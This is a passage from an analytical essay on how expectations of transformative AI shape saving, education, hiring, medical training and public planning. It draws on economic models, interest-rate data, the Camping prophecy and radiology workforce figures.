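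But useful leftovers are still worth less than they cost if the same money could have bought society something better. The money spent on an idle data centre would otherwise have gone towards something like a factory or housing. The people who benefit from cheap computing afterwards are also mostly not the ones who paid for it. A start-up that rents chips at a tenth of their old price gains from the bust, while a pension fund that lent against those chips may never get its money back.

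## Saving, schooling and careers: how people change their own plans

Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years may stop paying into a pension, leave university or put off having children. If that turns out badly, most of the harm falls on them and their family. Two people who expect it equally soon can make opposite choices about saving, because economic theory offers reasons both to save less and to save more.

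### Reasons to save less and to save more

Savings only help someone who lives to spend them and would otherwise be short of money. The more confident a person is that AI will kill everyone or make everyone rich, the less reason they have to save.

Suppose a worker has $100 to divide between spending now and spending in retirement, with no other income later. Let s be the chance that the money will still matter by then. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount to the worker's wellbeing, the best amount x to save is the one that maximises

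ln(100 − x) + s × ln(x), which gives x = 100s / (1 + s)

A worker who is certain to need the money saves $50. The best amount falls to $47 if the chance of needing it is 90%, $33 if it is 50%, and $9 if it is 10%. Reaching retirement with nothing would be so bad that it is worth saving a little unless the worker is certain that the money will be useless.

The argument for saving more is that wealth may decide who benefits from AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models identical households that expect AI to take over all human work at an unknown date. They expect productivity growth to jump from 1.8% to 30% a year on that date, and the wages people used to earn to go to whoever controls the AI. In the main version of the model, a household that is 10% richer than the others when this happens gets 10% more of the AI's labour.

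If there were only two households, each worth $100,000, each would get half. If one saved an extra $20,000, its share would rise to about 55%. But the other could do the same, and then each would be back to half, with both having given up $20,000 of spending. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma.

In the full model, households start by saving about 80% of what the economy produces. If they instead expect to share the AI's labour equally, whatever their wealth, they spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later.

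Competition for wealth also raises interest rates. One-year rates start at about 10% if households believe the timeline of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and about 16% if they believe the shorter one from the forecasting website Metaculus. Without the competition, both rates are about 3%. Rates rise despite high saving, which normally lowers them, because owning capital also gives a household a claim on future AI labour, and households will lend money only if high interest compensates them for giving up that claim.

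The extra saving pays for productive capital, which households can gradually use up if transformative AI never comes, so it is not wasted in the way that an unneeded data centre is. But households lose years of spending that they would have enjoyed more at the time.

Maresca accepts that a saving rate of 80% is extreme and that real households would respond less. Many could not save that much, and most probably do not hold the beliefs assumed in the model. The result that nobody gets ahead also depends on the households being identical. If only some expected transformative AI, or only some could afford to prepare for it, those households would gain at the expense of the rest.

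### What interest rates reveal

If many people decided to save less, lenders would have less money to lend and interest rates would rise. Some economists have therefore tried to use interest rates to work out whether investors expect transformative AI. The standard rule is

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of death, and g is the yearly growth in consumption. The curvature term γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

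With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ at 1 and no risk of death, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but everyone expected a 5% yearly risk of human extinction, the rate would be 8%. So expecting either a very good or a very bad outcome should raise rates.

The 30% example comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They had already compared the rule with actual rates in a forum post. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at only 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or market prices were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates. They thought investors were firmly rejecting timelines of under ten years.

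*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) used the same argument a few months later. It called a one-year real rate of 1.2% utterly at odds with AGI within 20 years. That goes too far, because a one-year rate depends on what people expect over the next year and would be low even if everyone expected AGI in 2035. The 30-year rate, still 1.6% then, was better evidence.

Real rates have nearly doubled since then. The 30-year rate reached 3.02% on 20 August 2026 (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, an investor's newsletter), and the ten-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in nominal ten-year rates since late February came from higher real rates rather than higher expected inflation.

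A bet at the end of 2022 that real rates would rise would have won, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to how soon transformative AI will come. Real rates rise when governments borrow heavily or companies borrow to build data centres, even if no household changes its plans. The rule also gives a real rate of about 3% even with ordinary growth of 2%.

But rates this low are compatible with a fair amount of belief in transformative AI. Suppose investors think there is some chance that 30% growth will start at once and last for ten years, and that growth will otherwise be 2%. With the same impatience and curvature as before, the ten-year real rate would be:

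| Chance of 30% growth | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 31% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a safe bond is most valuable to people if they stay poor, so futures where they do count for more in its price. A 10% chance of extinction within the decade would also add only about one percentage point to the rate. The ten-year real rate rose by more than that between the end of 2022 and December 2026. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not nearly certain of transformative AI within ten years, but weak evidence that they don't give it a 10% chance.

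It isn't clear that expecting transformative AI raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues found that, across many countries, real rates on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 percentage points higher when forecasters expected one percentage point more growth. But expected growth explained only about a quarter of the variation in rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Here, long-term yields fell rather than rose, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

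A standard economic model, taken at face value, would imply that the average AI release made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a slightly lower chance of extinction or limitless abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations, including that the gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save much of their income and want safe investments.

Maresca has since built a model of this kind with unequal households, in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca's work thus shows that expecting transformative AI could push rates above 10% or close to zero, depending on who owns what. We can't tell from interest rates whether ordinary people are changing their plans, so the evidence has to come from studies of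 people.

### Fear of nuclear war and of an early death

In a Gallup poll at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989 the figure was 29%. If fear of catastrophe leads people to save less, the effect should be visible in Americans' savings during the Cold War.

*Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982) compared the US private saving rate over the post-war decades with measures of how threatening nuclear war seemed. Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater, and the relationship was large and statistically significant in every test. Slemrod did not consider this conclusive. Taxes, pensions and inflation also changed during those decades, and one country's history offers few independent comparisons.

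A later study, Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1992), compared individuals using telephone surveys from April and October 1990, with 431 respondents by Chow and colleagues' count. People who expressed more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Chow and colleagues reverse this result in their 2023 paper, reporting that more fear went with more saving, but they report it correctly in their forum post.

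The 1990 surveys come close to isolating the harm caused by expectation itself, because all the respondents lived with the same nuclear weapons but differed in what they expected. However, fear was not randomly assigned, so people who worry about nuclear war may save less for some other reason that the surveys didn't measure.

Studies of individual life expectancy give stronger evidence of cause and effect. Chow and colleagues review several. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, researchers corrected people's pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely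 to finish college.

The experiment that corrected beliefs is the most relevant to AI, because it changed what people expected without changing their health. It suggests that a person who wrongly expects to die young will invest less in the future and end up poorer as a result. But these studies apply only to people who fear that AI will kill them. Someone who expects AI to take their job has reason to save more, while fear of nuclear war gives people no such reason.

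### A prophecy with a date

Harold Camping, president of the American Christian radio network Family Radio, taught that the end of the world would begin on 21 May 2011. The network spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used the prediction to test whether believers meant what they said, because true believers would expect money to be useless to them after that day.

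In the two weeks before the date, the researchers approached people leaving one of Camping's Bible classes in California. For comparison, they recruited members of a Seventh-day Adventist church, who expect a similar end of the world but do not claim to know when it will come. Each person chose privately between $5 immediately and larger amounts, up to $500, in four weeks. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether to pay out on a person's choice, so anyone who lied about their preferences could end up with the option they liked less.

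Half of the 29 Adventists would wait for $7 or less. Of Camping's 23 followers, 22 preferred $5 at once to $500 after the date, and the other asked for $200. The Adventists' median choice suggests that people value money four weeks away at about 5/7 of its face value. If Camping's followers were just as patient, a person who turned down $500 must have thought the chance of being able to use it, p, was at most

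p = 5 / (500 × 5/7) = 0.014

They were at least 98.6% sure the prophecy was true. Raising the chance from 6% to 50% that the choice would count made no detectable difference.

The sample was very small, and about half the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Ethics rules kept the researchers from offering larger sums, which might have tempted some of the believers. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can hold such a belief sincerely and lose money because of it. Several participants told the researchers that they were also making bigger decisions because of the date. News reports described believers who had emptied their bank accounts or wound down their businesses.

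Most people who expect transformative AI are far less certain than Camping's followers were. Someone who would normally wait four weeks for $7, but who thought there was a 20% chance that AI would make money worthless by then, would ask for $8.75. An experiment with 23 people could easily miss a difference that small. The financial decisions of Camping's followers, who were fully certain, are a poor guide to how people act on a 10% or 20% chance.

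When nothing happened on 21 May, the moderator of a believers' online message board suggested that Camping had misjudged the time and that the end would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed too, someone pointed out that the moderator had ignored daylight saving time. They kept moving the date by a day or less until Camping announced, two days later, that a spiritual judgment had taken place. AI forecasters also revise their dates, but not necessarily for the same reason. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier because of a new estimate of how fast AI was progressing, whereas Camping's followers had only a failed prediction to explain. The comparison matters more for someone who has already spent their savings, since admitting that the date was wrong would also mean admitting that they had spent the money for nothing.

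### What people have done because of AI

The evidence about AI is much thinner and mostly anecdotal. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he was not putting money into his retirement account because he did not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, one of the three people who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, told the magazine that he expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people were still around.

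These two men lead organisations that exist to warn about AI, so their example is weak evidence of how common such decisions are. People can also give up a pension to show that they are sincere, which is why Augenblick and colleagues kept their participants' choices private.

Students have left university for similar reasons. In 2025 *Forbes* described a student who had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology out of concern that AGI might kill everyone before graduation, and had gone to work for an AI safety organisation. A recent Harvard graduate gave the magazine a different argument for leaving early: if AI is about to automate a career, each year at university shortens that career by a year. Someone who accepts only this second argument, which concerns jobs rather than extinction, still has good reason to save.

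Fear of a changed job market is easier to see in data. In autumn 2025 the Computing Research Association surveyed US university departments, and 62% of those that replied said their computing programmes had fewer undergraduates than a year before. Some students may have stayed away because they expected AI to write most software by the time they graduated. Others may have been reacting to how few junior programmers companies were already hiring, or may have chosen a degree in AI instead. Only the first group changed its plans because of what AI might do later, and most of them still went on to study something else.

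Bigger changes of plan may be rare, since very few US workers in Anthropic's August survey expected AI to be able to do most of their job by 2030. But a few people could have made drastic changes that no one has counted, because pension providers do not record why customers stop contributing.

Expecting transformative AI can distress people even if they make no decisions because of it. Someone who lies awake because they expect to die within five years has suffered whether or not the forecast is right, and nothing that happens later makes up for it. People in AI safety have compiled guides to mental-health help for one another, including one in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write. These guides show that some people have wanted help, but they don't show how many people did or how ill they were.

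It can be hard to tell how much of a person's distress comes from expecting transformative AI. Someone prone to anxiety might have worried just as much about climate change or nuclear war if they had expected less of AI. The link is clearer for someone who slept well until they read a forecast. A therapist would presumably treat a fear of losing a job differently from a fear of extinction, because a worker can retrain or build up savings, while a person who expects extinction may feel that nothing they do makes any difference.

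### Which choices people can undo

A mistaken forecast does less damage if the person can change course afterwards. People who pause their pension payments, for example, can often make up the loss later. Suppose a 35-year-old stops saving $5,000 a year for five years and then starts again. With a return of 5% a year after inflation, the missed payments would have grown to about $98,000 by age 65. The saver could make up the difference by paying in about $2,000 more every year from age 40. That is unpleasant but possible for many people, although they may also have lost tax relief and employer contributions.

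Emptying the account is worse than stopping contributions, because the saver also loses decades of growth on the money already in it. Borrowing on the assumption that nobody will be around to collect the debt is worse still, because the borrower has to start repaying long before the forecast comes true or fails, whereas someone who has only stopped saving can wait to see whether it was right.

Giving up on saving could also be a mistake if the forecast is right. If AI does most of the work, wages may fall and most income may go to the owners of companies, land and computers. A worker with savings would then have a share of that income, while a worker without savings might no longer earn enough to buy a share. Even modest savings could matter a great deal, since an investment of $10,000 that grew by 30% a year would be worth about $138,000 after ten years.

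This argument for saving has weaknesses. Savings are useless if everyone dies, and unnecessary if governments share the gains from AI widely. Chow and colleagues point out that a government might also seize the profits of a company that developed transformative AI. The saver might own shares in firms that AI puts out of business. And if returns reach 30%, a person needs to save less to reach any given sum. Still, the argument undermines the common assumption that a short timeline makes a pension pointless, because a pension is pointless in only some of the futures that a believer in transformative AI should expect, and is worth more than usual in others.

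The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, gave worried readers similar advice in 2023. He told them to keep saving for retirement and not to take on debts they could not handle if life stayed normal.

A student who takes a formal leave of absence and comes back a year later has lost roughly a year's earnings and may have gained useful experience. Withdrawing altogether may make it harder to return, especially once the student has rent to pay or children to support. The MIT student left for a job in the field they cared about, so the decision did not clearly harm them, even if AGI takes decades. A student who drops out and does nothing because they believe nothing matters any more is likely to lose much more.

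Some career changes are also easier to reverse than others. A programmer who spends two years on AI safety research can probably go back to ordinary programming, but a person who turns down a place at medical school may not get another.

Decisions about having children can be the hardest to reverse. A couple who wait three years at 28 will usually still be able to have a child, but at 39 the same delay may mean they never do. They may be waiting because they fear the child would die young, or because they first want to know whether they will still have jobs. In the second case, setting a date to reconsider would limit the damage, because otherwise each new forecast that puts transformative AI two or three years away becomes a reason to wait again.

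## Hiring, training and public planning: acting before the technology can do the work

If one student avoids a profession because of AI, another can usually take the place, but not if a hospital system, company or government has closed it. An institution that stops training or hiring because it expects AI to take over will be short of people if AI is not ready in time. It can then recover only as fast as new people can learn the work.

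### A ten-year pipeline and a forecast five years too early

Suppose a country has 3,000 medical specialists, and training each one takes ten years. Every year 100 retire, 100 newly trained specialists replace them and 100 students start training. In year 0, forecasters expect AI to take over the work in ten years, so the government stops admitting students. But AI doesn't take over until year 15.

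The country has no shortage for the first ten years, because students already in training keep finishing. It is then 100 specialists short in year 10, 200 short in year 11 and 500 short, a sixth of the workforce, in year 14. From year 10 through year 14, patients go without 1,500 specialist-years of work (100 + 200 + 300 + 400 + 500).

Restarting the training helps only if the government does it very early:

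| Year in which training restarts | Specialists missing in year 10 | In year 14 | In year 19, if AI still can't do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |

Students who start training in year 5 finish in year 15, just as AI takes over the work. A government that corrects its forecast in year 5 therefore prevents none of the shortage. A government that waits until posts are empty has already lost ten classes of graduates. To catch up, it must train more than 100 people a year, using teachers from a workforce that is already too small.

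Closing the intake also spared the 500 people who would have started in years 0 to 4 from training for ten years each to practise for only one to five. In total, the country avoided 5,000 years of training and gave up 1,500 years of specialist work. That could be a reasonable trade if trainees did no useful work, but junior doctors treat patients. If AI takes over much later than year 15, or never, the country has also lost specialists who would have practised for decades.

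### Radiology after 2016

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten (quoted in The New Republic). An economist in the audience found the argument compelling at the time (Gans, *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*).

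Some medical students have said that AI makes them less likely to choose radiology. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong, Nugent and colleagues, 2019) reports a March 2018 survey of 322 students. About 29% agreed that AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, and 68% agreed that it would reduce demand for them. One-sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first would not consider it because of anxiety about AI, though that was only about a dozen people. In a US survey of 463 students, 21.4% ranked radiology first when they disregarded AI and 17.7% when they considered it, according to Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology*.

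The worry persists. RT Medical, a vendor, describes a 2026 survey of 401 Canadian students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Of those drawn to radiology, 33% said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them.

US programmes increased their training places in diagnostic radiology from 1,099 in 2018 to 1,230 in 2025, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. Unfilled places peaked at 35, or 3%, in 2020. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, counts places slightly differently and reports a rise from 1,208 in 2025 to 1,239 in 2026, with 98% filled.

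Hinton's prediction may have changed some students' plans, but it did not reduce the number of radiologists in training in the United States. Applicants outnumber places there, so another student takes the place of anyone who is put off. A medical student replying to Gong and colleagues pointed out that applications had risen by 38.8% between the 2014–15 and 2017–18 cycles (Radiology Business' *AI may cause anxiety, but medical student interest in radiology still growing*). In France, radiology fell from the most popular specialty in 2012 to seventh in 2017. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* links the fall to publicity about AI, but the comparison starts four years before Hinton made his prediction.

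A clearer decline came later, when applicants to diagnostic radiology fell by 15.5% from 2023 to 2026, according to APDR's figures. Applicants to all specialties fell by only about 2%. Francis Deng, a radiologist, attributes recent dips at least partly to uncertainty about AI and the economics of the field, according to RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever*. The decline began seven years after Hinton's 2016 remark, so recent progress in AI is a likelier cause than the remark itself. About 2,070 people still applied for roughly 1,250 places, but many also apply to other specialties, so some places could go unfilled even while applicants well outnumber places.

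Radiologists have become harder to hire. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), their number in the United States grew by about 10% in a decade, but their caseload grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and by March 2026 employers needed 130 days on average to fill a post. The growing number of scans explains the shortage better than Marit Health's claim that students believed Hinton and stopped applying, which the training figures contradict. But if US programmes had taken his advice from 2018 onwards, the country would be missing about 4,400 radiologists who could have finished a five-year residency by 2026.

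The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* estimates that Britain is short of 32% of the consultant radiologists it needs, or about 2,300 doctors, and forecasts a 40% shortage by 2030. The share of departments with a hiring freeze doubled in a year, to 38%. The College blames the freezes on hospitals' finances, not AI, although they resemble the pipeline example. Three-quarters of departments use AI, but only one in five say it has reduced their workload. Departments spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, overtime and temporary doctors, enough to pay more than 3,000 consultants.

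Hinton was more accurate about the technology than about radiologists' jobs. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that he has since said he was speaking only about image analysis, and that some models do beat radiologists on benchmark tests. But a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, and insurers and regulators usually want a physician to sign the report. Radiologists also do more than read scans, and those at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Faster reading can even create more work. Scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, after American hospitals replaced film with digital images.

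Other occupations may not follow the same course. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that radiology is unusual, and that Hinton's comment sounded more like an offhand remark than a forecast. The first point is persuasive for jobs such as programming, where the law rarely requires a qualified person to approve the result. The past ten years also cannot show that a radiologist who qualifies in 2031 will have work in 2045.

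### Cutting staff because of what AI might do

Companies can act on an expectation much faster than medical schools can. Many companies that cut staff citing AI were acting on its potential rather than its current performance, according to a summary by AlphaSense, a market research company, of a survey of executives by Davenport and Srinivasan, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026. If the executives gave their real reasons, these layoffs are harms caused by expectations of AI.

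Companies that attribute job cuts to AI may have had other reasons for them. AlphaSense also points to slower sales and earlier overhiring, and a company may prefer to tell investors about AI than about weak demand. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had deployed AI agents in finance that were already displacing workers. Lower expectations of AI would not have saved those jobs. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that some companies cut jobs to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do them. Those workers lose their jobs because their employers expect the investment to pay off.

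Some employers have changed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive accepted that cutting costs with a chatbot had gone too far. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers over three years because automated quality systems had fallen short. A Ford vice president said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and feeding it design requirements would be enough (SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026)). Ford's case is clearer evidence of misplaced confidence in AI than of premature layoffs, since some of the 350 engineers were promoted. Ford still credits AI with part of its improvement in quality.

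Nobody knows how common such reversals are. SHL, a company that sells employment tests, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. Among the Americans, 19.1% said that AI had replaced them and they were later asked to return. The headline of Hong (2026), *‘AI rebounding’*, gives this as nearly a fifth of *replaced* workers, but SHL's percentage is of all its American respondents. If the same share of all employed Americans had been replaced and asked back, that would be roughly 30 million people, whereas Bussewitz writes of AI-era job cuts affecting tens of thousands. Some respondents probably understood the question differently from how SHL meant it.

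Forrester, a research firm, reports that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. It expects companies to quietly reverse half of those layoffs, offshore or at lower pay (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). If that forecast is right, much of the work will return, but the original workers won't get their old terms back and will have lost wages in the meantime.

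The cuts have not clearly benefited employers either. Gartner, another research firm, found that 80% of the companies it surveyed had reduced their workforce, but that the reductions were not associated with higher returns (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*). A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) reports that their team analysed millions of employee reviews and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs, and concluded that layoffs turn staff against AI and cancel the expected productivity gains. However, companies already in trouble are more likely to cut staff, so poor results after layoffs do not prove that the layoffs caused them.

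A company that dismisses its call-centre staff can hire again within months, but a halt in junior recruitment is harder to make up for. Horses for Sources' *Don't hide behind AI to trim your belly fat* argues that entry-level jobs also produce a company's future managers and experts. Each company may hope to hire experienced people from its competitors later, but that won't work if they have all stopped training them.

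### What programmers produce with AI

Before cutting staff, a company needs to know how much more the remaining workers will produce, which depends on what it counts as output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Adopting successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by 50% and releases of finished software by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages such as review and testing, where people still do much of the work.

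Suppose a company with ten programmers wants to keep its output the same. Measured by commits, it needs 10 / 2.8, or about four programmers. Measured by releases, it needs 10 / 1.3, or about eight. If it keeps four and each publishes 30% more releases, it will publish only about half as many releases as before. Releases are an imperfect measure too, since each one may now contain more.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technology chief ordered in June 2025 that merged pull requests (accepted proposals to change the code) per engineer double within a year. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Their more cautious estimate, which excludes company-wide trends, is that AI raised output 1.46-fold.

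Reviewers could not keep up, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with written comments from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so the reduced review had not caused obvious damage by then.

This executive's high forecast was roughly right. The company's total pull requests grew about threefold while pull requests per developer doubled, so the number of developers must have grown by about half. If the forecast had been wrong, the company would have missed a target but would still have had the people to do the work.

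Results like these go out of date quickly. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in the first half of 2025. In August it began another experiment with newer tools, but by February 2026 it considered the results unreliable, partly because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI (METR (2026)). A company that based its hiring on the first result would have planned around obsolete tools. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that better AI may also ease the bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found.

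### Budgets, interest rates and public services

A government can make the same mistake with its budget. Suppose it collects $1 trillion a year in taxes, and revenue grows in line with the economy. If it plans for 4% growth because of AI and gets 2%, revenue will be about $113 billion below plan in the fifth year, and the shortfall over the five years will total about $325 billion. If it has already committed the money, it must borrow, raise taxes or cut services. Faster growth in year six would make any debt easier to repay, but would not undo the earlier cuts to services.

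If AI will soon let companies produce more, a central bank might be able to keep interest rates low without causing inflation. But companies and households may spend their expected gains before the extra output exists, which calls for higher rates. Expected AI growth therefore supports low rates only if supply grows at least as fast as spending. If companies and households spend more and the growth doesn't come, prices will rise.

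There is much less evidence that governments already act this way than that companies do. Horses for Sources notes that the US government was cutting civil service jobs while it expanded trials of generative AI, but this does not show that officials expected AI to replace the people they dismissed.

An older case shows how long a public body can keep paying for technology that doesn't deliver the expected benefit. US regulators approved software to help read mammograms in 1998, after encouraging trials, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in 2001. By 2010 clinicians used it for about 74% of mammograms, according to Mousa. But in a study with data from 1998 to 2002, clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancer. Medicare kept paying extra until 2018. It had relied on trials of existing software,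 which are a much safer basis for a decision than a forecast of what AI will do in five years.

### The years between now and superintelligence

Dan Wang, a writer on technology and China, thinks talk of superintelligence discourages people from planning. Because the debate swings between utopia and apocalypse, he argues, it "forces thinking to be obsessively short term", and people lose interest in problems five or ten years away (Briefly's *How AI is making us think short-term*). Wang doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would win a decisive advantage, but he is not sceptical of AI itself. He thinks countries should spend decades working it into their factories and institutions.

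Wang observed this effect but did not measure it, and companies that expect superintelligence soon are still building power plants and data centres meant to last for decades. His point also depends on how confident people are that such AI is coming soon. Suppose a government can spend $6 billion on training nurses, with benefits worth $10 billion from year five onwards. A 20% chance that AI makes the nurses unnecessary by then cuts the expected benefit to $8 billion, which still justifies the cost. Cancelling the programme would make sense only if that chance exceeded 40%. Some forecasters think it is that likely that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything within a couple of years. But a hospital might still need nurses long after such AI exists, just as hospitals still needed radiologists after AI beat them on benchmarks.

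### Training people for work that disappears

Continuing to train people can also be a mistake. If AI in the pipeline example had taken over on time, in year 10, and the government had kept admitting 100 students a year, 1,000 people would have spent a combined 5,500 years preparing for work that no longer existed. Much of the harm would have fallen on these trainees, rather than on patients, as it does when a country trains too few specialists.

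Programming courses may already face a milder version of this. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) argues that a developer's main skill is now evaluating code, not writing it. A course that mostly teaches students to write code could therefore prepare them mainly for a shrinking part of the job. But colleges can't simply drop such courses. He et al. cite research showing that the ability to check and correct AI's output is still concentrated among experienced developers, who learned by writing code themselves.

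The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that, judging from radiology, most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, unless there is a leap to something like AGI. Several of the forecasts from late 2026 would place that leap before a resident who starts in 2026 has qualified. A medical school could limit the damage from either error by dividing long training into stages that each prepare people for useful work. It could then decide how many people to admit to the later stages when it knows more about what AI can do.

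## Neglected problems: where money and attention move away

Expecting transformative AI can lead people to neglect other problems in three ways. They can move money, staff and attention to AI, leave a problem for future AI to solve, or decide that it isn't worth solving because the world is about to change so much. This neglect can go unnoticed. A country that trains too few radiologists will eventually notice the empty posts, but if a foundation stops paying for malaria nets because AI seems more urgent, the families who would have received them may never know.

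| How the neglect arises | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources move to AI | A foundation cuts its malaria grants to pay for AI safety research | The budget for another problem falls as expectations of AI rise, and the funder gives AI as the reason |
| People wait for AI | A government postpones a carbon tax because it expects AI to make clean power cheap | People who hear that AI will help become less willing to act now |
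| The problem seems pointless | A donor stops supporting a school because its pupils will never need to work | Support falls for projects that pay off late, but not for projects that pay off soon |

A rise in AI spending does not by itself show neglect, since the money might otherwise have gone on office buildings or share buybacks.

There is the least evidence for people giving up on problems as pointless. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says AI companies' promises imply that the US government may not need to fund science at all, because AGI will soon produce great scientific discoveries. But the institute does not cite a budget that officials cut for this reason. The clearest cases are still individuals, such as the researchers who stopped saving for retirement.

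### Eric Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, has openly argued for something close to waiting for AI to solve climate change. On 1 October 2024 he spoke at an energy summit held by a think tank that he funds, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. An interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep to its climate goals. Schmidt replied that the world would miss the goals anyway, because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". He also expected companies to use energy more efficiently to avoid large power bills, as ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* reports.

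Even if Schmidt is right that the world will miss its climate goals, the size of the miss matters, because warming of 2.5°C would do less damage than warming of 3°C. He also treats AI and limits on emissions as alternatives, although a government can encourage AI research and tax carbon at the same time.

Waiting can still be sensible if the future solution is likely enough and cheap enough. Suppose a country can avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide now for $100. If it waits until 2040, the tonne will have done $50 of damage by then. Removing it from the air will cost $20 if AI has transformed the technology and $300 if it hasn't, all in today's money. If q is the chance that AI succeeds, the expected cost of waiting is

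50 + 20q + 300(1 − q) = 350 − 280q

Waiting costs less on average than the $100 needed to act now only if q is above about 89%. At 50%, waiting costs $210. But if avoiding the tonne now would cost $250, as it might for some long-distance flights, waiting is cheaper once q exceeds about 36%. So Schmidt's bet is most reasonable for emissions that are very expensive to cut today. It is a poor reason to keep an old coal plant running when wind power would be cheaper.

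### Whether a promised technology weakens present effort

Climate researchers use the term *mitigation deterrence* for the risk that a promised remedy will make people do less to cut emissions now. They have mostly studied carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and solar geoengineering, which would reflect sunlight to cool the planet. In *Little big*, Markusson (2025) considers the risk from carbon removal real and doubts that policymakers take it very seriously. He also presents arguments that the risk is small, including that carbon removal is too minor to deter anything. That argument is harder to apply to AI, which attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year and whose promoters promise far more.

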